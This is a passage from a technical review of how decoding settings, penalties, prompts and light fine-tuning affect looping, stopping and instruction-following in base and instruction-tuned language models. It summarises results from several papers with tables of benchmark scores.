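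Suppose that self-reinforcement raises the fourth token's probability from 80% to 92%. Pure sampling would still have an 83% chance of leaving the loop before completing ten more copies. Top-p sampling could not leave it unless the probability fell again. Greedy decoding was already stuck at 80%.

Lowering the temperature makes a loop harder to escape. If the decoder applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a token with an original probability of about 82% is certain to be the only one left to sample.

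Chen and Wang measured how often repeated text locks a model into a loop, using eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model 150 passages, including English and Chinese sentences, list items and code, each repeated up to 200 times. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten copies, depending on the model. Under pure sampling, none were. All eleven models were instruction-tuned, so post-training does not remove the tendency to get stuck.

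A model can stay in a loop without a lock. Chen and Wang also asked two of the models for structured output, such as tables, JSON records and long lists. They did this 360 times per setting, with a limit of 3,000 tokens.

| Decoder | Qwen3-4B: loops that reached the limit | Llama-3.1-8B: loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
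| Pure sampling | 24 | 0 |

The recommended settings combine a temperature of 0.6 with truncation. Without truncation, every token keeps some chance of being sampled, so escape is always possible. Even so, most of the loops remained. If the model has a one-in-several-thousand chance of escaping on each repetition, it will usually run out of tokens first. In these tests, the low temperature did more harm than the truncation. Pure sampling eliminated Llama's endless loops, but the share of its outputs with at least 90% of the requested items fell from 52.8% to 23.1%.

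### What a penalty can repair

A penalty lowers the loop token's logit, and whether that reopens the exit depends on whether the penalty keeps growing. Subtracting a fixed amount d divides the token's odds by e^d. If the alternatives are tokens that the text has not used yet, they carry no penalty, and the position stays locked as long as

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) − d ≥ ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

For p = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so a penalty of 1 raises the locking threshold from 90% to 96.1%, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 99.45%. Self-reinforcement can push a token's probability above both thresholds. After 200 copies, the typical loop token had a probability of about 99.7% or more in all eleven models.

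The next table continues the four-token example, assuming that the fourth token remains the weakest as its probability rises. It shows that token's probability before the top-p cut and whether the position is then open or locked.

| Copies so far | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 per earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80%, open | 60%, open | 77%, open |
| 5 | 92%, locked | 81%, open | 87%, open |
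| 10 | 97%, locked | 92%, locked | 92%, locked |
| 20 | 99.9%, locked | 99.7%, locked | 99.3%, locked |
| 50 | 99.9%, locked | 99.7%, locked | 87%, open |

The fixed penalty, which works like a presence penalty, delays the lock by a few copies. With the growing penalty, a frequency penalty, the model still locks into the loop at first, but it can leave again at the 48th copy, and the loop becomes less likely with each copy after that. This requires the decoder to count each token's uses over the whole text. The popular program llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which caps the penalty.

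In ten of the eleven models, 77% to 100% of passages still ended up locked in a loop when Chen and Wang added a presence penalty of 1 to top-p sampling. A frequency penalty over the full text left none locked at the end, but it also penalises every comma and "the". On the structured tasks, a frequency penalty of 0.1 over the last 4,096 tokens reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced from 66.1% to 43.3%.

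The DRY penalty, common among people who run models locally, targets repeated passages instead of single tokens. It applies when a token would extend a word-for-word match with earlier text, and grows exponentially with the length of the match. By default, a match of two tokens lowers the next token's logit by 0.8, and a match of ten lowers it by about 70. To protect formatting, DRY restarts the match at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Matches in JSON or short lines of dialogue therefore stay short, and the penalty stays small. Chen and Wang found 199 loops across six models with DRY switched on, and all of them had at most seven tokens between restarts.

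DRY also reduced accuracy on two standard sets of mathematics problems, by between 2.5 and 14.2 points. The largest loss was on the harder set, MATH-500, where Qwen3-4B fell from 83.0% to 68.8%. Mathematical derivations have to reuse expressions, and in one case Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. On many of the other problems lost under DRY, the model ran out of tokens. When users explicitly asked the model to repeat a text, success fell from over 90% to about 10%. Chen and Wang note that DRY's developers found almost no loss on the easier problem set with a 70-billion-weight model, so the loss may depend on the model and the task's difficulty.

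Chen and Wang's alternative penalises a token according to how many times it has already followed the same 24 tokens. A loop soon triggers the penalty, but a derivation can reuse a short expression without triggering it. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed within about a point of what the recommended settings gave. Across five models and 1,800 structured outputs, loops that reached the limit fell from 319 to 1.

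Changing the decoder almost eliminated looping, but it did not make the outputs much more complete. The average share of requested items produced rose by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and Qwen3-4B still produced only 36.3% of them. Many of the outputs that had looped would probably have been incomplete even without looping.

### Texts that never end

A decoder locked in a loop also never selects the end-of-sequence token, so the text continues until it reaches an external limit. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that a decoder can make a text endless even when the model's own distribution would always end it. If a network's internal values stay within fixed bounds, as normalisation layers ensure, the probability of stopping never falls below some positive minimum ξ. Under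 pure sampling, the chance that the text is still going after t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks towards zero, so pure sampling will eventually leave any loop.

The researchers then constructed a network that always ranks the end-of-sequence token last. Under pure sampling, its texts still end with probability 1. But any decoder that discards at least the least probable token at every step will always discard end-of-sequence, so its texts never end. Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p can all fail in this way.

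The proof shows only that such networks exist, so Welleck and colleagues also looked for the problem in trained ones. In small recurrent networks, an older architecture, up to 12% of greedy continuations reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text, while no purely sampled continuation did. They also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia paragraphs, and 37.9% of its greedy continuations had not ended by the 500-token limit.

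They then altered the model so that its probability of stopping could only rise:

P(stop at step t) = 1 − s₀ × s₁ × … × s_t

The network computes each factor s from the text so far, but none can exceed 1 − ε. With ε = 0.0025, the value used for GPT-2, the product of these factors falls below one half after at most 277 factors. End-of-sequence is then more probable than all other tokens combined, so greedy decoding has to stop. Every continuation from this version ended within 500 tokens.

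The guarantee made the model worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 20.9 to 27.3. A stopping probability that can never fall poorly suits the middle of a sentence. The decoder can also prevent endless texts without changing the weights. Welleck and colleagues modified top-k and top-p to keep the end-of-sequence token among the candidates at every step, and Hewitt and colleagues' rule raises that token's score as the reply grows. Keeping the token available guarantees that the text eventually ends, but it may still loop until then.

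### Loops in reasoning models

Post-training can also make looping worse. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) assembled 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and distinguished loops of digits from loops of statements. The base model Qwen3-8B-Base fell into digit loops on 20.6% of the problems and statement loops on 1.7%. For Qwen3-8B, its post-trained version, which reasons at length before answering, the figures were 18.9% and 10.4%. The 14-billion-weight pair showed the same pattern, with statement loops rising from 0.2% to 5.4%. Reasoning models write much longer texts and so have more chances to loop, which means the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

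In the statement loops, the model first returned to the same few ideas in different wording, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait", and only later repeated its text exactly. A penalty on exact repeats can therefore act only after the reasoning has stalled.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems. They counted a response as looping if some 30-word sequence appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4%. The smaller model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. In one case, the researchers had the larger model continue greedily from just before the point where the smaller model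 began to loop. It made progress on the problem, so greedy decoding alone was not enough to cause the loop.

Pipis and colleagues attribute such loops to errors in learning and illustrate this with a small example. A network learns to imitate walks through a maze with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. At the junction, the walks in the training data take the correct path 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A perfect learner with greedy decoding would always take the correct path. But a network that has not learned which path is correct divides the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. A trained network with 85 million weights behaved much like this, reaching the goal in 5.5% of greedy runs, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

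Self-reinforcement also appeared in the maze. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that did nothing but return to the start, the network at first behaved as before. But after it had gone back several times, its probability of going back again climbed towards 100%.

Raising the temperature breaks these loops but doesn't correct the wrong probabilities. In a version of the maze where the training walks also tried other paths, the network reached the goal 72% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. Its walks averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner would have needed about 25.

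## How well does a base model follow instructions when only the decoder changes?

A decoder that avoids loops and stops in time produces readable text, but that text may still not answer the request. Two experiments from 2024 measured how well base models follow instructions when only the decoder changes. Zhao and colleagues varied the standard decoding settings, and Hewitt and colleagues tested the three hand-written rules described earlier.

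### Changing the standard settings

Zhao and colleagues gave the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 the opening requests of the 80 conversations in MT-Bench. They used URIAL's decoding settings (a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15) but not its prompt. The replies averaged 6.61 out of 10. Adding the prompt, which contains three sample exchanges, raised the average only to 7.00, while the official instruction-tuned version scored 8.06.

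The remaining gap of 1.45 points is larger than the 0.90 points between the tuned Mistral model and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 8.96 on the same requests. To turn 6.61 into a recovery rate, we also need the base model's score with a worse decoder. MT-Bench scores cannot fall below 1, so even if the worse decoder produced only useless replies, URIAL's settings would recover at most (6.61 − 1) ÷ (8.06 − 1), or 79%, of the gap between that decoder's score and the tuned model's.

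The figures for a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B, are more realistic. The table shows its first-turn scores without any examples in the prompt. The last column is the recovery rate from switching to greedy decoding without a penalty. The target for that rate is 8.27 points, the score of Meta's instruction-tuned version.

| Starting decoder | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1.15 | Recovered by greedy decoding, no penalty |
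|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 3.88 | 1.90 | 51% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 5.21 | 4.32 | 30% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.6 | 5.44 | 5.12 | 25% |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 5.91 | 5.26 | 10% |
| Temperature 0.3, no truncation | 6.04 | 5.81 | 4% |
| Greedy decoding | 6.14 | 6.30 | – |

The same greedy replies recover half of the gap when compared with pure sampling, but almost none of it when compared with sampling at a temperature of 0.3. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding improbable tokens, which does not require greedy decoding. Adding top-p with p = 0.6 to pure sampling recovers 36% of the gap.

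The repetition penalty made little difference to greedy decoding but halved the score at a temperature of 1. A likely reason is that the penalty moves probability to unlikely tokens. Suppose the right next word is "the", which the text has already used, and it has a logit of 15 and a probability of 98%. The other 2% is spread over thousands of unlikely tokens that the text has not used. Dividing the logit by 1.15 lowers it to 13.0 and cuts the odds of "the" to a seventh of their previous value, so the unlikely tokens now have a combined probability of almost 13%. Greedy decoding still picks "the" because no single unlikely token comes close to it, but sampling picks one of them about once in every eight such steps.

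With the penalty applied in both settings, switching from a temperature of 1 to greedy decoding raises the score from 1.90 to 6.30, a recovery rate of 69%. Part of that gain comes from repairing damage the penalty caused.

It is unclear whether the penalty helps greedy decoding. Top-p has no effect at a temperature of 0, so the three greedy scores in each sweep, one for each value of p, should be for the same text. For Llama they ranged from 6.14 to 6.16 without the penalty and from 6.22 to 6.35 with it. For the tuned Mistral model they ranged from 7.40 to 7.62, so the judge's scores alone can vary by more than the penalty seems to add. With the URIAL prompt, the penalty lowered Llama's greedy score from 7.34 to 6.90.

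AI2 did not use the same decoding settings everywhere with its URIAL prompt. The example script in the prompt's code repository runs AlpacaEval with a temperature of 0.3 and a penalty of 1.1. Comparing a prompted base model with an unprompted one is therefore informative only if both use the same decoding settings.

### Why tuned models barely react to the decoder

Zhao and colleagues ran the same sweep on Mistral's instruction-tuned model. With the penalty of 1.15, all twelve of its scores were between 7.40 and 7.97. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, it scored 7.48, while the Llama base model scored 1.90. The two models come from different developers, but the Mistral base model was also sensitive to the decoder, especially to temperature.

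The researchers attribute this to instruction tuning reshaping the distribution, so that even high-variance sampling produces good text. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that tuning lowers entropy. In the earlier example of a 2% risk per token, fewer than 2% of 200-token texts stayed clean. If tuning cuts the risk to 0.02%, 96% stay clean. Truncation could therefore fix nearly all of the base model's replies, but only the remaining 4% of the tuned model's. Temperature and penalties matter less for the same reason. When one token has a probability of 99.99%, dividing its odds by seven still leaves it at 99.9%.

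The apparent benefit of instruction tuning therefore depends on the decoder. If Llama's tuned version is as stable as Mistral's, it leads its base model by about 4.4 points under pure sampling and about 2.1 under greedy decoding. Roughly half of the larger lead would then come from avoiding bad samples, which a user could also do by switching the base model to greedy decoding.

The evidence for this stability comes from one tuned model with about 7 billion weights, tested on single replies to 80 requests. The choice of decoder can matter more in longer outputs, where Chen and Wang's instruction-tuned models fell into loops. Tuning can make a model robust to its decoder, but doesn't always.

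### Three rules in place of training

Hewitt and colleagues wrote a decoder whose main function is to favour stopping, which none of the settings in the sweep does directly. They applied it to the base model Llama-2-7B and compared the results with those from the same model after instruction tuning on LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with carefully chosen responses. Both models used greedy decoding. On AlpacaEval's instructions, the base model won 2.4% of the comparisons on its own and 24.4% with the decoder's rules.

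Hewitt and colleagues then removed one rule at a time. The table's descriptions of the failures are based on their explanation of why they needed each rule.

| Rules in use | Failure that the missing rule treats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | – | 24.4% |
| Without the rising end-of-sequence score | Running on after the answer | 10.4% |
| Without the penalty on used tokens | Writing variations on the first sentence | 14.3% |
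| Without the fixed shifts to 15 tokens | Copying the prompt's formatting, or refusing | 16.3% |
| None | – | 2.4% |

The most valuable rule adds 0.06 to the end-of-sequence score for every token written so far. Greedy decoding stops once this bonus exceeds the lead that the most probable other token has over end-of-sequence. At the end of a paragraph, end-of-sequence might have a probability of 5% and the best alternative 40%. The alternative is eight times as probable, and the bonus makes up for that after 35 tokens. In the middle of a sentence, end-of-sequence might have a probability of one in a million and the best alternative 90%, and the bonus would need 229 tokens. The bonus depends only on the number of tokens written, so any information about where a text can reasonably end comes from the base model's probabilities.

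The same schedule applies to every request, however long the answer should be. Hewitt and colleagues' 56 development instructions include a short calculation and a research proposal on microplastics with a hypothesis, methodology and expected outcomes. After ten tokens, which is enough for the calculation, the rule has less than doubled the odds of stopping. According to a note in the code, all replies ended before 250 tokens, so the research proposal had to fit into about 200 words.

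The penalty on used tokens deals with a milder kind of repetition than the loops described in the previous section. During development, the researchers noticed that base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept rephrasing it instead of adding to it or concluding.

Of the 15 fixed shifts, eight lower a token's score and seven raise it. Three of the lowered tokens are the angle brackets and vertical bar in the tags that mark the user's and the assistant's turns in the prompt. The base model tended to copy these tags, so lowering their scores repairs a problem that the prompt format helped to create. The other five are the words behind the mistaken refusals. The seven raised tokens gain one point each, which multiplies their odds by 2.7. They include the symbols for lists and headings, the line break and the exclamation mark. The exclamation mark has the code comment "for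 positivity".

The rules partly depend on one another, so the ablations do not show how much of the gain comes from each. Removing one rule at a time lowers the score by 14.0, 10.1 and 8.1 points, a total of 32.2, but all three together raise it by only 22.0. The penalty on used tokens does not apply to the end-of-sequence token, so it makes stopping 4.5 times more likely relative to any used token. Stopping earlier leaves less room for repetition. A reply with only one of the failures may still lose its comparison, so fixing two of them can help little until the third is fixed.

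### What the scores leave open

With a 50% win rate as the target, the rules recover (24.4 − 2.4) ÷ (50 − 2.4), or 46%, of the gap. But win rates are not a linear scale of quality. Moving from 2.4% to 12.4% takes a far greater improvement than moving from 40% to 50%. Chess Elo ratings instead use the logarithm of the odds of winning. The base model alone won once for every 41 losses, and with the rules it won once for every three. On the logarithmic scale, the rules recover 69% of the gap, and the losses from removing rules one at a time add up to 85% of the total gain, compared with 146% in percentage points. The data don't show which scale is better, so "about half" and "about two-thirds" are both fair readings.

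Both figures come from comparisons with a model tuned on 1,030 examples, which is much less capable than a commercial assistant. Developers usually train commercial assistants on far more data and then improve them with reinforcement learning.

Zhao and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval with GPT-4-Turbo as the opponent, using the same decoder settings that had given base models more than 6 points on MT-Bench. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral's base model won 2.9% of the comparisons and Llama's won 3.0%. The URIAL prompt almost tripled Mistral's win rate, to 8.1%, though it had added only 0.4 points to the model's MT-Bench score of 6.6. MT-Bench may therefore overstate how much of the prompt's effect the decoder can replace.

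The judge is another source of doubt, because language models that grade replies may give higher scores to answers that merely look good. Seven of the 15 shifted tokens promote lists, headings, line breaks and a friendly tone. Hewitt and colleagues removed the 15 shifts only all together, so it is unclear where their 8.1 points come from. They could come mostly from fewer refusals and fewer copied tags, which would be a real improvement, or partly from formatting that raises the judge's scores.

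Overfitting to the test is less of a concern, since the researchers ran the AlpacaEval test set only after they had settled the rules. Whether the rules work for other models is unknown. The code refers to tokens by their numbers in Llama-2's vocabulary, and the choice of words reflects that model's tendencies. The researchers also ran training experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, but they did not test the rules on it. Llama-2-7B comes with no such assurance, so its response to the rules may come partly from assistant-like text in its training data. Both teams used base models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have been trained on more text of that kind.

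Hewitt and colleagues doubt that training teaches a model anything like the decoder's rules. They claim only that the decoder is a constructive proof that some simple operations can make a pretrained model follow instructions. One working example is enough to prove this, but it doesn't establish how good the resulting assistant is.

The paper includes three replies that the researchers did not select for quality. Asked how kickball is played, the model with the rules wrote that it resembles baseball, except that players use their feet, then described the aim of the game and the two teams. Asked how US states got their names, it described the country's size and population and early settlers' search for gold. Asked for famous actors who had started their careers on Broadway, it introduced a list of actors but listed musicals and films, from *The Boys from Syracuse* to *Hello, Dolly!*. The researchers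 judged all three replies coherent but only the first one good, and added that many other replies were more reasonable.

The last two replies stay on the general subject, end in time and avoid loops, so the rules did what they were designed to do. But the replies lack the content the user asked for, and no rule scores a token by whether it answers the question. The rules use the request only in the penalty on used tokens, which in the published code also covers the words of the request, so "actors" becomes less likely to appear in a reply to a question about actors.

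## What do prompts and light tuning show that the base model already knows?

With Hewitt and colleagues' three rules, Llama-2-7B wrote coherent replies that often lacked the content the user asked for. Either the base model does not know that content, or the rules fail to bring it out. Short prompts and small amounts of training can help decide which, because they contain too little information to teach a model much about the world.

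### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If this is true, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 requests and responses. The researchers took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others. On 300 new requests, crowd workers rated the tuned model's reply as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They rated it equal to or better than the reply from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time.

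These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and the comparison left out the untuned LLaMA, so it does not show how much the 1,000 examples added. The decoder may also have helped, since the researchers sampled with a top-p of 0.9, a temperature of 0.7 and a repetition penalty of 1.2.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that chat requests mostly test style. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it picked the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24%. In further runs, formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 worked solutions, while reasoning errors kept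 falling up to the full 7,500.

The experiment gives a reason to be cautious about win rates, which much of the evidence for the hypothesis relies on. It is weaker evidence that training created the mathematical ability, because a thousand school problems contain very little mathematics compared with a pretraining corpus.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis must specify a target score, because the last few points on any task may require a lot of information. None of their three base models solved more than 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Their best result for that model, 78.4%, took about 150 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as much. Most of the score therefore took little information to reach, which supports the hypothesis, but the last 6.2 points took far more.

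Post-training reduces the number of bits a model needs to reach its best score. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained version. Part of this effect may come from GSM8K's own training problems, which the developers had included in post-training.

### Which tokens change

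In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning affects a model's choice of individual tokens. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, the tuned version of Llama-2-7B, answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

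The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three mostly reflected style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and the beginnings of numbered lists. Factual words were usually the base model's first choice. In one answer, these included "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length. The two models also differed less as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's style, and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

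But in this test the base model always continues the tuned model's text. If the two models disagree at 22.3% of positions, and each disagreement is independent of the others, more than half of the base model's own greedy replies would differ from the tuned model's within three tokens. The real figure is probably higher, because disagreements are most common at the start. After that, the base model would be continuing different text, and the test didn't measure ranks on that text.

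High agreement between models is also easy to reach, because grammar and spelling determine many tokens. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-weight reasoning model with a 1.5-billion-weight base model and found that disagreement persisted at about 30%. The two models therefore still agreed about 70% of the time, despite their very different size and training.

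A change that affects only a few tokens is not necessarily simple. Hewitt and colleagues compare this with chess, where a weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time. Working out which of the weak program's moves to change, and what to play instead, could still require most of the strong program's knowledge of chess. This was one reason they wrote their three rules, which test directly whether a simple change is enough.

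An example in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on one token. The task is to find the total price of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The tuned Llama-2 model calculated the three amounts correctly and added them to get $694. Given the same text up to the total, the base model would have written an 8 instead of the 6. A count of changed tokens gives this digit the same weight as the change from a heading mark to "To" at the start of the answer.

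Chen and colleagues also measured how far restyling alone can go. They kept all the layers of the base model fixed except the last, which converts the network's internal state into a score for each token. They then trained an addition to this output layer to imitate the tuned model's next-token probabilities:

scores = (W_base + ΔW) × h_base(text so far)

Here h_base is the internal state that the base model computes from the text, W_base is its output layer, and ΔW is the trained addition. Adding ΔW can change which token the model predicts from a given state, but not how the network combines the earlier tokens to compute that state.

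The edited model did as well as the fully tuned one on tests of toxic and harmful replies. Across the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2, the edit recovered 58% of the gain from tuning on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. On the pastry problem, the base model had added up the three prices per dozen and answered $203. The edited model set out the steps as the tuned model did and got all three amounts right, but added them up incorrectly and answered $894.

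The edit is confined to the output layer, but in Llama-2-7B that layer contains about 131 million weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only this layer produced neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a single layer can extract. The 58% therefore measures only what changing one layer can recover, and a different small change might recover more.

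### Three examples in a prompt

If tuning mostly supplies a style, a prompt might supply it too. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that describes a helpful and honest assistant and then gives three requests with example answers. The answers address the question in a friendly tone, list the main points and end with a short summary.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. On the five qualities other than safety, Llama-2-7B averaged 3.16 without examples and 4.34 with URIAL, while its tuned version averaged 4.36. Mistral-7B scored higher with URIAL than its tuned version did. But replies in the style that the prompt demonstrates score higher on qualities such as clarity and engagement. Lin and colleagues also noted that the open models remained weak at coding and mathematics, with or without URIAL.

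Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, where each request has a follow-up. The table shows six of their nine pairs of models.

| Base model | First reply: URIAL | First reply: tuned version | Second reply: URIAL | Second reply: tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
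| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version only on first replies, and only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. Across all nine pairs, the tuned versions led by an average of 0.8 points on first replies and 2.0 on second replies. GPT-4-Base averaged 6.50 over both replies, compared with 8.99 for the tuned GPT-4, and most of that gap came from the second reply. The prompt does not account for all of the first-reply scores, since some base models scored more than 6 points with URIAL's decoding settings alone.

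Much of the second-reply gap seems to come from the prompt. URIAL's three conversations each stop after one answer, so a base model has no example of a follow-up to imitate. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up to each conversation, Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original three and added three two-part conversations under a separate heading, the score reached 6.71, which closed 58% of the gap to the tuned version.

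With up to about 50 examples, each a single exchange, Mistral-7B-v0.2 wrote equally good first replies whether the examples were in the prompt or used for fine-tuning. But adding more examples to the prompt lowered its second-reply score below that of the unprompted base model, while fine-tuning on more of them raised the score almost to the level of the official tuned version. Since the training examples contained no follow-ups, the model's ability to handle follow-ups must have come largely from pretraining.

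Zhao and colleagues also changed the relation between the questions and answers in the prompt. These are the first-reply scores with URIAL's three examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| The three answers in the wrong order | 5.04 | 5.69 |
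| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete examples, so the base models apparently did not need to be shown that an answer should fit its question. Mismatched pairs made their replies worse, because the models continued the pattern of answers that do not fit.

With three more examples, chosen because they raised the benchmark score, Llama scored 7.81 with correct question-answer pairs and 6.98 with answers alone. Answers alone produced about half of the gain over using no examples, compared with over 80% for the original three. Pairing therefore raises the score once the examples are good enough, although the researchers had selected the additional examples as pairs.

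### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues did the same with training. Their method, response tuning, replaces each instruction with an empty string, so nothing in the training data links a response to a request. They used LIMA's examples and compared each model with a version trained on the full instruction-response pairs.

Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. Response tuning recovered 86% of the gap, or 93% on the logarithmic scale of the previous section. Response-tuned OLMo-7B won 43.7%. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses begin by rephrasing the request, which might have taught the models how responses relate to requests. Removing most of this rephrasing barely changed OLMo's result.

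Hewitt and colleagues suspected that the base model already connects requests with suitable answers. To test this, they took pairs of instructions from the Alpaca dataset and checked how often a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction. The base Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases and its instruction-tuned version in 77.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

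A model can pass this test and still almost never answer a request. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model puts 95% of its probability on more requests, 0.08% on tiramisu recipes, 0.02% on answers that fit other requests and the remaining 4.9% on other material. A tiramisu recipe is four times as likely as an answer that doesn't fit, but pure sampling would produce one only about once in 1,250 attempts. Greedy decoding would probably produce another request, and lowering the sampling temperature would make that outcome more likely.

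The probability of a particular answer y is a product of two factors:

P(y | request) = P(some answer follows | request) × P(y | request, some answer follows)

Response tuning can make a model answer more often without changing the relative probabilities of different answers, which were set in pretraining. If the share of answers rises from 0.1% to 90% and tiramisu recipes still outnumber other answers four to one, the model will write a tiramisu recipe 72% of the time.

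However, the competing response in the ranking test belongs to an unrelated request, so a model can often choose correctly by topic alone, without having to tell a good tiramisu recipe from a bad one. The test may also understate how well the models can match responses to requests. A long text usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so a short unrelated response can rank above a long suitable one.

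Hewitt and colleagues found that even examples of general assistant answers were unnecessary. They fine-tuned the two base models on one narrow task at a time, then tested them on the same broad set of requests.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
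| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how US states got their names, the model trained only on poems explained in ordinary prose that most names come from geographical features or early settlers. The model trained on mathematics also answered in prose, but usually ended with four hash marks and a number, as its training solutions did. It used the full format of those solutions only when a request resembled a school mathematics problem.

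The poems and programs have little in common with a good answer about state names, so training on them cannot have supplied the answer's content. They do share its structure, a request followed by something that fulfils it. Chess games have this structure too, but the model trained on them answered almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most games begin with one of very few moves, so the opening of a reply is extremely predictable. Models trained on the other narrow datasets still did far worse than fully instruction-tuned models, with win rates similar to that of the three-rule decoder.

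### When the answer does not use the knowledge

In all these cases, the base model could give a good answer once something made answers more likely. The case is harder when the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability even though its internal state contains the information needed for the right one.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested models on 748 pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Each model had to say whether a statement was true or false. Laubrock compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" directly, so the choice of decoder did not affect the result. For each model, Laubrock also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the network's internal state just before it replies.

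The table shows the results as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher for "True" than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Statements and model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Negated, Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| Various facts, OLMo 2 7B | 94% | 90% | 89% |
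| Various facts, Apertus 1.5 8B | 92% | 84% | 88% |

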